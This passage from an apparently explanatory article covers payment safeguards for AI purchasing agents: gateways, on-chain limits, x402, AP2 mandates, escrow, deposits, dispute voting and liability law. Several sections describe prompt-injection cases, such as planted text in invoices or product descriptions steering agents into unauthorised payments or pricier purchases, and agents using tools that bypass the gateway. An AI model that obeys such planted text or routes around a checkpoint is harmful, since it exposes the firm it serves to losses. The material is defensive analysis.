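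The researchers tested the system on health alerts, stock orders and traffic signals. Over 50 trials, the average decision took 1.82 seconds, compared with 1.42 seconds without the blockchain. The contracts blocked 14 unsafe actions that the unprotected version carried out. Throughput fell from about 55 to 45 transactions per second, and requests began to queue when more than 50 agents ran at once.

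These results show that a contract can check actions without much delay on a small private network. They do not show how the system would perform in a hospital or at a real junction, because the outside services were simulated and the contracts checked only for violations of rules the researchers had written. The delay would be longer on Ethereum, where each recorded approval has to wait for a block.

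In this design, a program called the gateway carries out approved actions. If the gateway called the traffic system without an approval, or if the agent had its own password for that system, the contract could not stop the lights from changing.

### A gateway off the agent's machine

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, keeps its policy in a database instead of on a blockchain. The gateway runs on a separate computer that the agent has no password for, so a misled agent cannot edit the policy.

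Every message from a user carries a code calculated from the message and a secret key the user shares with the gateway. The message also has a single-use number and a timestamp, which by default can be at most 300 seconds old. When the agent wants to use a tool, its software must name the latest verified message. The gateway then checks whether that user's role permits the tool, whether the recipients, file locations and web addresses are allowed, and whether the request exceeds a rate limit. Text in a document that is presented as the owner's orders does not give the agent the owner's rights, because it has no valid code.

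Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times, and counted an attack as attempted if the model tried the dangerous action in any run. The 14 models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model per case, refused half. With the gateway in place, no attack reached the tool it targeted. Kodathala acknowledges that this result follows directly from the set-up, because the policy barred the attacker's role from using those tools.

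The test on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated agent tasks, is closer to the purchasing agent's situation. In its banking tasks, the gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. It blocked all seven tool calls, including payments and password changes, that two models attempted because of planted text. But no attack fully succeeded even without the gateway, so the measured attack success rate was zero with and without it. The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

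The identity check made no difference in the banking test because the agent carried out the planted instructions with the user's own rights. A doctored invoice would get past the check at the firm in the same way. The gateway would accept that the firm had started the task, and only the list of recipients could stop the payment.

The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to reach a decision. This figure covers only the local calculation, so a gateway that read each permission from a blockchain would be slower.

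Kodathala also tested the gateway with two programs for running agents. If a program's own tools for files, web pages and system commands remained switched on, the model used those and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala suggests three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

- A checking program searches the agent's settings for tools that bypass the gateway.
- A closed network makes the gateway the agent's only connection to the outside.
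- The gateway keeps all the passwords and adds them only to requests it has approved.

Under the last remedy, a bypassing tool has no password, but some harmful actions don't require one. An agent with open internet access could post the price list on a public website, so the firm also needs the closed network.

### Where to check the rules

Some researchers want to put as many checks as possible in contracts. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes TIVA (Trustless Intent Verification for Autonomous Agents), which checks the user's intent entirely on the chain. The user signs a mandate, for example to buy up to three units of a certain item at $100 each from one seller before a certain date. The agent attaches the mandate to its payment. A wallet contract checks the signature and rejects the payment if the item, quantity, price, seller or date breaks the mandate's terms.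 For recurring tasks, the user can write standing rules into a contract.

Acharya argues that this removes the need for an intermediary whose approval everyone has to trust. The agent cannot change the checks, and the seller receives public evidence that the user authorised the purchase, which should reduce disputes. Zero-knowledge proofs would let the agent prove that it had stayed within a spending limit without revealing the limit.

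TIVA exists only as a design. Acharya analysed its security by argument and left a prototype and gas cost measurements to future work. Acharya's claim that a thief with the agent's key could do nothing without the user's signature is too strong, because the agent may store signed mandates itself. A thief who broke into the agent's computer could take both the key and the mandates, and make any purchase the mandates still allowed.

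*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that spending caps, approved recipients, time limits and revocation belong close to the wallet, where they work even if the rest of the agent's software misbehaves. It would leave judgements about what a mandate means, or whether a permitted supplier is a sensible choice, off the chain, with signed logs and a person to decide doubtful cases. It also warns that on-chain rules can be rigid, expensive and too public for a company's policies.

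The two positions are closer than they appear. TIVA's checks compare names, numbers and dates, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* would also put most of these checks near the wallet. Acharya also accepts that an agent could make undesirable purchases within its mandate, and relies on users to write mandates carefully. In TIVA, "intent" therefore means the part of a user's intention that the user has written down as exact conditions.

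Zero-knowledge proofs could address the privacy objection, and measurements could settle the cost objection. Neither would let a contract determine what the firm needs or verify what is inside a parcel. Splitting the checks between the account and an off-chain reviewer suits the purchasing agent better. The account enforces the caps and the supplier list, while the reviewer considers whether the firm needs more paper. If the reviewer makes a mistake, the caps still limit the loss.

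### Paying for a web request with x402

The purchasing agent may also need small digital services, such as a credit report on a new supplier for 0.50 USDC. Many of these services accept payment through x402, a protocol for small payments named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025, and *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 75 million x402 transactions in a recent 30-day period.

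Coinbase's *x402* describes the usual sequence, which can be condensed to six steps:

1. The agent requests the report, and the server replies with the code 402, the price and the accepted ways to pay.
2. The agent signs a payment authorisation and sends it with a second request.
3. The server checks the authorisation, often through a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain for it. According to Cloudflare, the facilitator never holds the money.
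4. If the authorisation is valid, the server prepares the report.
5. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
6. The server sends the report to the agent, together with a confirmation of the payment.

Payment and delivery are not atomic, because the payment happens on the chain and the delivery happens on the web. If the agent's balance runs out between steps 3 and 5, the server has prepared a report that nobody pays for. If the server crashes between steps 5 and 6, the firm has paid for a report it doesn't receive. The nodes have no record of the crash, so they cannot undo the payment in response.

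A server can change whether payment or delivery comes first, but this only shifts the risk between the buyer and the seller. If the buyer pays first, the seller might not deliver the report, and if the seller delivers first, the buyer might not pay. The only way to protect both without trust is to make payment and delivery happen together, which a contract can do for two tokens but not for a token and a web page.

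According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), x402 is designed to separate the check in step 3 from the payment in step 5 so that it can handle many requests quickly, but the separation also causes several types of security fault. *APEX* (2026) cites one attempt to join payment and service more closely, an extension called A402 that explores "atomic service channels". Even if this works for digital services, it would not ensure that physical goods are delivered.

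Coinbase warns buyers to be careful about whom they pay, because payments under x402's two main schemes cannot be reversed once settled. A buyer could also pay twice if the first payment is still waiting for confirmation and its agent signs another instead of checking what happened to the first.

Coinbase's software for buyers can cap each payment, cap total spending over a period, and restrict the recipients. These limits run on the agent's server, not on the chain, so an intruder who took control of the server could remove them. The firm could instead keep 20 USDC in a separate account for small web purchases, which would limit its loss to that amount even if every other limit failed.

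Larger orders need a way to hold the buyer's money until delivery. Mohammadkhani and colleagues point out that none of x402's three payment schemes had a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. Coinbase's buyer software now also lists a scheme called "auth-capture", the usual term for payments that a buyer authorises first and the seller collects later.

### Valid steps with an inconsistent result

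Jiang and colleagues looked for such gaps systematically in x402 and three other agent payment protocols. They used Tamarin, a program that either proves that a rule holds in every possible run of a protocol or finds a run that breaks it. The runs can include delayed, repeated and reordered messages. Many of the rules had the form

effect at time *i* ⟹ matching requirement at some time *j* < *i*

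One rule was that a server could deliver a report only after a payment for that report had settled. Other rules tested whether one authorisation could cause several payments.

Of the 86 cases the researchers examined, 46 reproduced known problems or served to calibrate the method, and 40 revealed previously undocumented inconsistencies. Even when every participant followed the protocol correctly, the transaction as a whole could contradict what the user had authorised. For each violation they kept, the researchers added the missing condition to their model and showed that the rule then held.

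Of the 40 findings, the researchers confirmed ten representative ones across the protocols with test code, data formats or executable traces. They also checked the new x402 findings against three implementations. Some of the others may be gaps in a specification that careful developers have already closed in their software, so the total is not a count of proven attacks on working services.

A rule that checks past events mainly protects the seller. The firm instead wants assurance that delivery will follow every payment, but by Schneider's theorem, no run-time check can enforce this.

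### What signed mandates prove

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to prove that a user authorised an agent's purchase, and it does not require a blockchain. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, describe its three signed documents:

- An intent mandate, signed by the user or the user's software, states the goal, such as "buy 20 boxes of A4 paper".
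- A cart mandate, signed by the seller, lists the goods that the agent has chosen.
- A payment mandate, signed by the user's wallet, authorises a particular means of payment for that cart.

These signatures let the seller, the wallet and any later auditor check that nobody has altered the transaction. The mandates can also contain constraints, such as a list of approved recipients or a range of permitted amounts.

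AP2's security document, as quoted by Louck and colleagues, calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on these constraints to limit the damage. But the constraints have no effect unless a developer sets them. In version 0.2.0, one of the two sample shopping agents sets none, so a developer who starts from that sample gets no protection from them.

Even complete constraints apply only to the purchase, not to the reasoning behind it. Louck and colleagues showed that text in a seller's product description could change what an agent bought while every signature remained valid. In one group of tests, the text made a factual claim about the products and contained no instructions. An agent using a model from the same line as those in AP2's samples switched to a more expensive product in 73.3% of trials.

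This type of manipulation worked to some degree on all 17 Google models in the study. It worked only 1.2% of the time on one of the two models from other companies, which suggests that training can help. However, a seller or wallet provider that relies on AP2 usually cannot choose which model a customer's agent runs.

The researchers also built a defence that compares the cart with the seller's listing and blocks carts that do not match. It finds no mismatch if the agent has been persuaded to buy a product that was already on the page. In that case, it asks the user to confirm any spending that the original request did not authorise. If the user has stated a budget, the defence does not need to ask about purchases within it.

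The purchasing agent has the same weakness. Suppose an approved supplier offers similar paper for 120 and 190 USDC, and a misleading description persuades the agent to choose the more expensive one. Both prices are below the cap of 200, so the account pays, and the extra 70 USDC is an in-policy loss. A budget of 130 USDC for this order would have prevented the loss, but to set it, someone at the firm would have needed to know roughly what the paper should cost.

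### Failures and partial remedies

| Failure | Example | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint | The agent sends the price list from a webmail page that bypasses the gateway | Keep the passwords in the gateway and block all other connections |
| False report | The carrier reports a delivery that went to the wrong address | Require confirmation from the firm's warehouse as well |
| Stale permission | A supplier's website accepts an order an hour after the firm has revoked the agent's permission | Read the permission again before each order, and grant short permissions |
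| Payment without delivery | A server collects 0.50 USDC and crashes before it sends the report | Keep prepaid purchases small, and hold larger payments until delivery |
| Irreversible act | A supplier cuts custom-made shelves before the firm notices that the agent ordered the wrong size | Have a person approve such orders, or agree on a waiting period before work starts |
| Rule that misses the intent | The agent buys 20 boxes of paper that the firm already has in stock | Compare orders with stock records, and review unusual ones |

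## Deposits, disputes and legal responsibility

When no check can prevent a failure, the firm can still make it unprofitable, arrange compensation in advance, or hold someone liable afterwards. A smart contract can help with the first two if it holds money before anything goes wrong, but liability requires a person or company that a court can reach.

### Payment held in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the buyer's payment until someone accepts the delivery. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard contract that does this for agents' jobs. The standard is still a draft. An order for 150 USDC of paper would go through these steps:

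1. The firm's account creates a job that names the supplier, an evaluator and an expiry time.
2. The two sides agree on the price, and the firm's account pays 150 USDC into the contract.
3. The supplier ships the paper and submits a 32-byte reference to the work, such as a hash of the shipping note.
4. The evaluator accepts or rejects the work. The contract then pays the supplier or refunds the firm.
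5. If the evaluator has not decided by the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund.

The evaluator can be a person, a company or another contract, such as one that checks a zero-knowledge proof. It can also be the firm itself, but then the firm could keep the paper, reject it and get its money back. An independent evaluator removes this danger, though a supplier that has delivered still gets nothing if the evaluator makes no decision before the job expires. Crapis and colleagues provide no appeal, so a rejection or an expiry is final.

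The sample code also departs from the specification. The specification requires the buyer to state the expected price when paying, so that the supplier cannot raise it at the last moment. The sample payment function has no field for this, and the contract would collect the higher price if the firm's account had approved that much. The sample code can also pay the evaluator a fee, but only for work the evaluator accepts, which gives the evaluator a reason to accept bad work. An administrator can also replace the code or raise the fees until they consume the whole payment.

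The firm's rule allows only direct transfers to the three suppliers, so the firm would have to extend it before the agent could use escrow. The account would have to allow the escrow contract and also check the supplier and evaluator named in each job. If the firm only added the contract to the allowlist, the agent could pay anyone by creating a job with a stranger as the supplier and an accomplice as the evaluator.

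### How large a deposit has to be

Escrow can return the firm's 150 USDC, but it does not compensate the firm for the delay. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, a developer promoting a system called AgentBond objected that the worst outcome for a dishonest agent is not getting paid. AgentBond requires the agent to deposit funds from its own wallet, and the client receives them if the agent fails.

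Suppose a supplier has been paid 1,000 USDC for five orders and could fill them with worthless paper that costs it 100. Its gain from cheating is *G* = 900 USDC. Let *p* be the probability that the firm notices, proves its case and wins the deposit *D*. If there is a 60% chance that the firm notices and a 50% chance that it then wins, *p* is 0.3. The supplier keeps the 900 either way, so its expected profit from cheating is

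*G* − *pD*

Cheating does not pay if this is below zero, which means

*D* > *G*/*p* = 900/0.3 = 3,000 USDC

With a deposit of 2,000 USDC, the supplier would still expect to gain 300 USDC by cheating. If it also has to return the 900 USDC when it loses the dispute, its expected profit from cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pD*, which is negative for any deposit above 2,100 USDC.

Honest suppliers sometimes lose disputes too. If this happens with probability *q*, honesty costs *qD* on average, and the condition becomes

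*D* > *G*/(*p* − *q*)

For *q* = 0.05, the deposit must exceed 3,600 USDC. An honest supplier would then lose 180 USDC on average for every 1,000 USDC of orders, and would probably add this loss to its prices. No deposit is large enough if the procedure penalises honest suppliers as often as dishonest ones.

Evaluators could put down deposits as well. A developer in the *ERC-8183* thread proposed choosing evaluators at random, weighted by deposit, so that clients could not pick their own. The developer wanted evaluators to lose more from corruption than they gained. A deposit larger than the gain is enough only if a corrupt evaluator is certain to lose it. If the chance of losing it is 30%, the deposit again has to be more than three times the gain.

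### Where deposits fail

The condition compares the deposit with the cheat's gain, which may be far smaller than the victim's loss. If the purchasing agent emails the price list to a stranger, the firm might lose a contract worth 50,000 USDC even though nobody gains anything. A deposit of 3,000 USDC would cover 6% of the loss.

A deposit also deters only someone who wants to keep it. The money belongs to the company that runs the agent, so the language model loses nothing when a contract takes it. A model that follows planted instructions will probably do so regardless of the deposit, although the company may choose a safer model or test it more carefully to protect its money. The deposit also doesn't deter a thief who has copied the agent's key, because the thief didn't put up the money.

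Schemes that rely partly on reputation are weaker when suppliers can easily create new identities. Suppose a marketplace asks for a deposit of only 1,000 USDC because it expects an expelled supplier to lose future business worth another 2,500. The combined 3,500 USDC would deter a supplier that can't come back, but one that can return under a new name risks only the 1,000, so each attempt to cheat brings an expected profit of 900 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 600 USDC. Demanding the full deposit from every new identity prevents this, but it also excludes honest newcomers who can't afford it.

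The deposit has to stay locked until the firm has had time to find a fault, since a supplier that can withdraw it on the day of delivery has little to lose. Locking up deposits is expensive for honest suppliers. One with 40 customers like the firm would have 120,000 USDC tied up, at a cost of 9,600 USDC a year if it borrows at 8%. Using one deposit of 3,000 USDC for all 40 customers would be cheaper, but the supplier could then gain 36,000 USDC by cheating them all at once.

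### Who decides a dispute

The contract can't check whether the paper was worthless, so the probability *p* depends on who decides. One solution is to name an arbitrator in advance, as ERC-8183 does with its evaluator. A trade association could inspect the paper and has the expertise to judge it, but both sides have to trust it, and its fee has to be low enough for an order of 150 USDC.

Another solution is a jury of people who hold a certain token. The contract can draw jurors at random or let every holder vote, usually with more weight for those who hold more tokens. It cannot check whether a juror's answer is true, so it rewards or penalises jurors according to how the others voted. This encourages honest votes if each juror expects the others to be honest, but a juror who expects the majority to be wrong also expects to be penalised for voting honestly.

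Votes are slow and expensive, so many systems hold one only after a challenge. On Polymarket, for example, a website where people bet on future events, a second challenge to a proposed outcome sends the question to holders of the UMA token, whose votes count in proportion to their holdings (The Defiant, 2026).

A 2026 dispute shows how such a vote can depend on the wording of a question. Traders had bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. Two proposals to resolve the market as "No" were each challenged. Polymarket then stated in a note, quoted in Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026), that confirmation after the deadline did not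 count.

Nobody disputed that Strategy had sold the coins in May. UMA's voters had to decide whether the market's question was about the sale or its confirmation. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) gives a trading volume of more than $60 million, while the financial company Galaxy (2026) gives $301 million, perhaps because it counted related bets with other deadlines. After the dispute went to a vote, the price of a "Yes" share fell below one cent, so traders expected "No" to win. In a $237 million market the year before, UMA's voters had decided that an outfit Ukraine's president wore was not a suit, although several news organisations had called it one.

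The voters may also have money on the result. A Wall Street Journal analysis, republished by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over a year, more than 300 in total, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. The ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. UMA penalises voters who side with the minority, but that does not deter a trader whose bet is worth more than the penalty.

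UMA's supporters have a reasonable reply. Only 0.2% of Polymarket's contracts lead to a UMA vote. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from people who had lost bets. One voter who also traded argued that people without a stake spend at most five minutes on a dispute, while traders look for the best evidence. But traders benefit from evidence that favours their own bets, even if it is not the best evidence.

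In October 2026, Polymarket began testing new contracts that can take outcomes from UMA, Chainlink or other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). This would help with bets on prices, which a data feed can settle, but it would not have settled what "sells any bitcoin by May 31" meant. The firm should therefore write its delivery terms clearly enough for a stranger to apply, and say whether a parcel counts as delivered when it arrives or when the warehouse confirms it.

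### The theft from The DAO

Even a contract payment that is considered final can be reversed if enough people agree. In 2016, an investment fund called The DAO held ether in an Ethereum contract. The contract paid out an investor's share before lowering the investor's recorded balance, and in June somebody used this flaw to withdraw the same share repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

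The nodes had executed the code as written. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it, so some people argued that the withdrawals were not theft. The code also kept the stolen ether locked for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers and users time to respond.

On 20 July 2016, most node operators switched to new software with a special rule that, at block 1,920,000, moved the fund's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. No owner had signed a transaction for this. In the notation used earlier, the new state was not δ(*s*, *t*) for any valid transaction *t*. The change altered only the balances. The old blocks still record the theft, although the change is often described as rewriting history.

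Some operators rejected the new software and continued the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the reversal never happened. Nodes enforce a contract's result only as long as the people who run them agree on the rules.

The firm can't expect similar help with a bad payment. Ethereum did not reverse the Bybit theft in 2025, although far more money was involved. The firm has a better chance with the company that issues USDC, which can freeze tokens at an address, or with a court that can order a supplier to repay.

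### Whose act it is in law

A court first has to decide whether an order placed by software binds anyone. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. It offers an answer to this question and covers AI techniques, smart contracts and dealings between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). A model law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it.

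Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the software's actions. Article 6 applies the same principle to terms written in computer code. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attribution, which means deciding whose act it was. If they have not agreed on one, the act is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change that.

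If the purchasing agent orders 2,000 boxes of paper instead of 20, the order therefore counts as the firm's. The firm could have agreed with its suppliers that only orders within the agent's on-chain permission count as the firm's. The account's limits would then determine both what the account pays and what the firm owes, even for orders placed on a supplier's website.

UNCITRAL also drafted an optional Article 8 for unexpected actions. It prevents the supplier from relying on the order if the firm could not reasonably have expected the action and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. A supplier that has sold the firm 20 boxes a month for years should probably notice an order for 2,000. A supplier that planted misleading text to obtain the order would certainly have known that the firm did not expect it. The firm may find it harder to prove that it could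 not reasonably have expected the action, because prompt injection is a well-known risk.

Attribution doesn't determine who pays for the damage. Article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other laws, and under Article 10, using an automated system does not excuse a failure to comply with the law. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* likewise treats a person or institution as the legal principal, while noting that an agent may depend on a model, a data provider and a wallet operator. The firm may have claims against those companies under its contracts with them, but the supplier can still hold the firm responsible.

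### The Ooki DAO judgment

Some developers have tried to ensure that a court has nobody to hold responsible. A US company, bZeroX, ran a trading platform on Ethereum contracts and held keys that let it change the code or suspend trading. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO (later named Ooki DAO), an organisation whose token holders vote on how to run the software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the platform beyond the reach of US law.

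The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together without forming a company. The law that the CFTC enforces applies to any "person", which includes associations. The court also treated smart contracts as code that is not necessarily a contract in the legal sense. This is compatible with the Model Law, under which code can contain a contract's terms but does not automatically do so.

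The court's *Judgment* (2023) ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading. It also required the DAO, and any US web hosts and domain registrars that received notice of the order, to remove the DAO's trading website. It did not order Ethereum node operators to do anything. A court can make a platform hard to find and hold its operators liable while the contracts remain on the chain.

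Nobody appeared for Ooki DAO, so the court took the CFTC's properly pleaded facts as true and entered a default judgment. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that such judgments have limited force for later cases. The judgment also did not decide how much an individual token holder would owe, because it was against the DAO itself.

### Recent laws on harm by AI systems

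California no longer allows an agent's operator to argue as a defence that the agent caused harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, applies this rule to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault, and the person suing still has to prove a claim under existing law.

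The European Union has moved in a similar direction for consumers with its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for injury, damage to private property and lost data, so the firm could not use it to recover a bad payment. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. For now, a dispute between the firm and a supplier depends mostly on ordinary contract law and on what each side can prove.

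### The chain record as evidence

Suppose the firm denies authorising a payment of 200 USDC. The chain records which key signed the request, which account paid whom, and the account's code and limits at the time. Neither side can alter this record, and a supplier can use it to show that the payment was within the agent's permission.

| Question in the dispute | What the chain shows | What else a court would need |
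|---|---|---|
| Which key approved the payment? | The key that matches the signature | Nothing more |
| When did the firm approve it? | When the payment entered a block, but not when someone signed it | Logs from the signing software |
| Who controlled the key? | Nothing | Access records for the server or hardware |
| Why did the agent pay? | Nothing | The prompt, the documents it read and its output |
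| Did the goods arrive? | At most, that someone reported a delivery | Warehouse and carrier records |

The Bybit theft showed that a valid signature does not prove that the signer meant to approve the transaction. The address that submitted a transaction can also mislead a court, because under ERC-4337 that address belongs to the bundler and the agent's signature is inside the submitted data.

The on-chain record omits some events. Requests that fail validation never reach the chain, so there may be no trace of a hundred failed attempts before the one that succeeded. Unused delegations are also missing, so if the firm claims it had also signed a narrower delegation, it has to produce the signed message and show when it was signed.

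Non-repudiation is the property of a record that keeps a party from credibly denying an act or the authority behind it. Bucci and Lu argue in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that it depends on how an organisation creates, protects and keeps its records as well as on cryptography. Without a record of the authority behind an action, an auditor may be able to see that the action happened but not whether it followed the principal's policy. The firm should therefore keep the agent's prompts, the invoices it read and the logs of who could use its key, and store them where the agent cannot change them. If the firm also publishes a daily hash of these files, it can show that it did not edit them after the dispute began.
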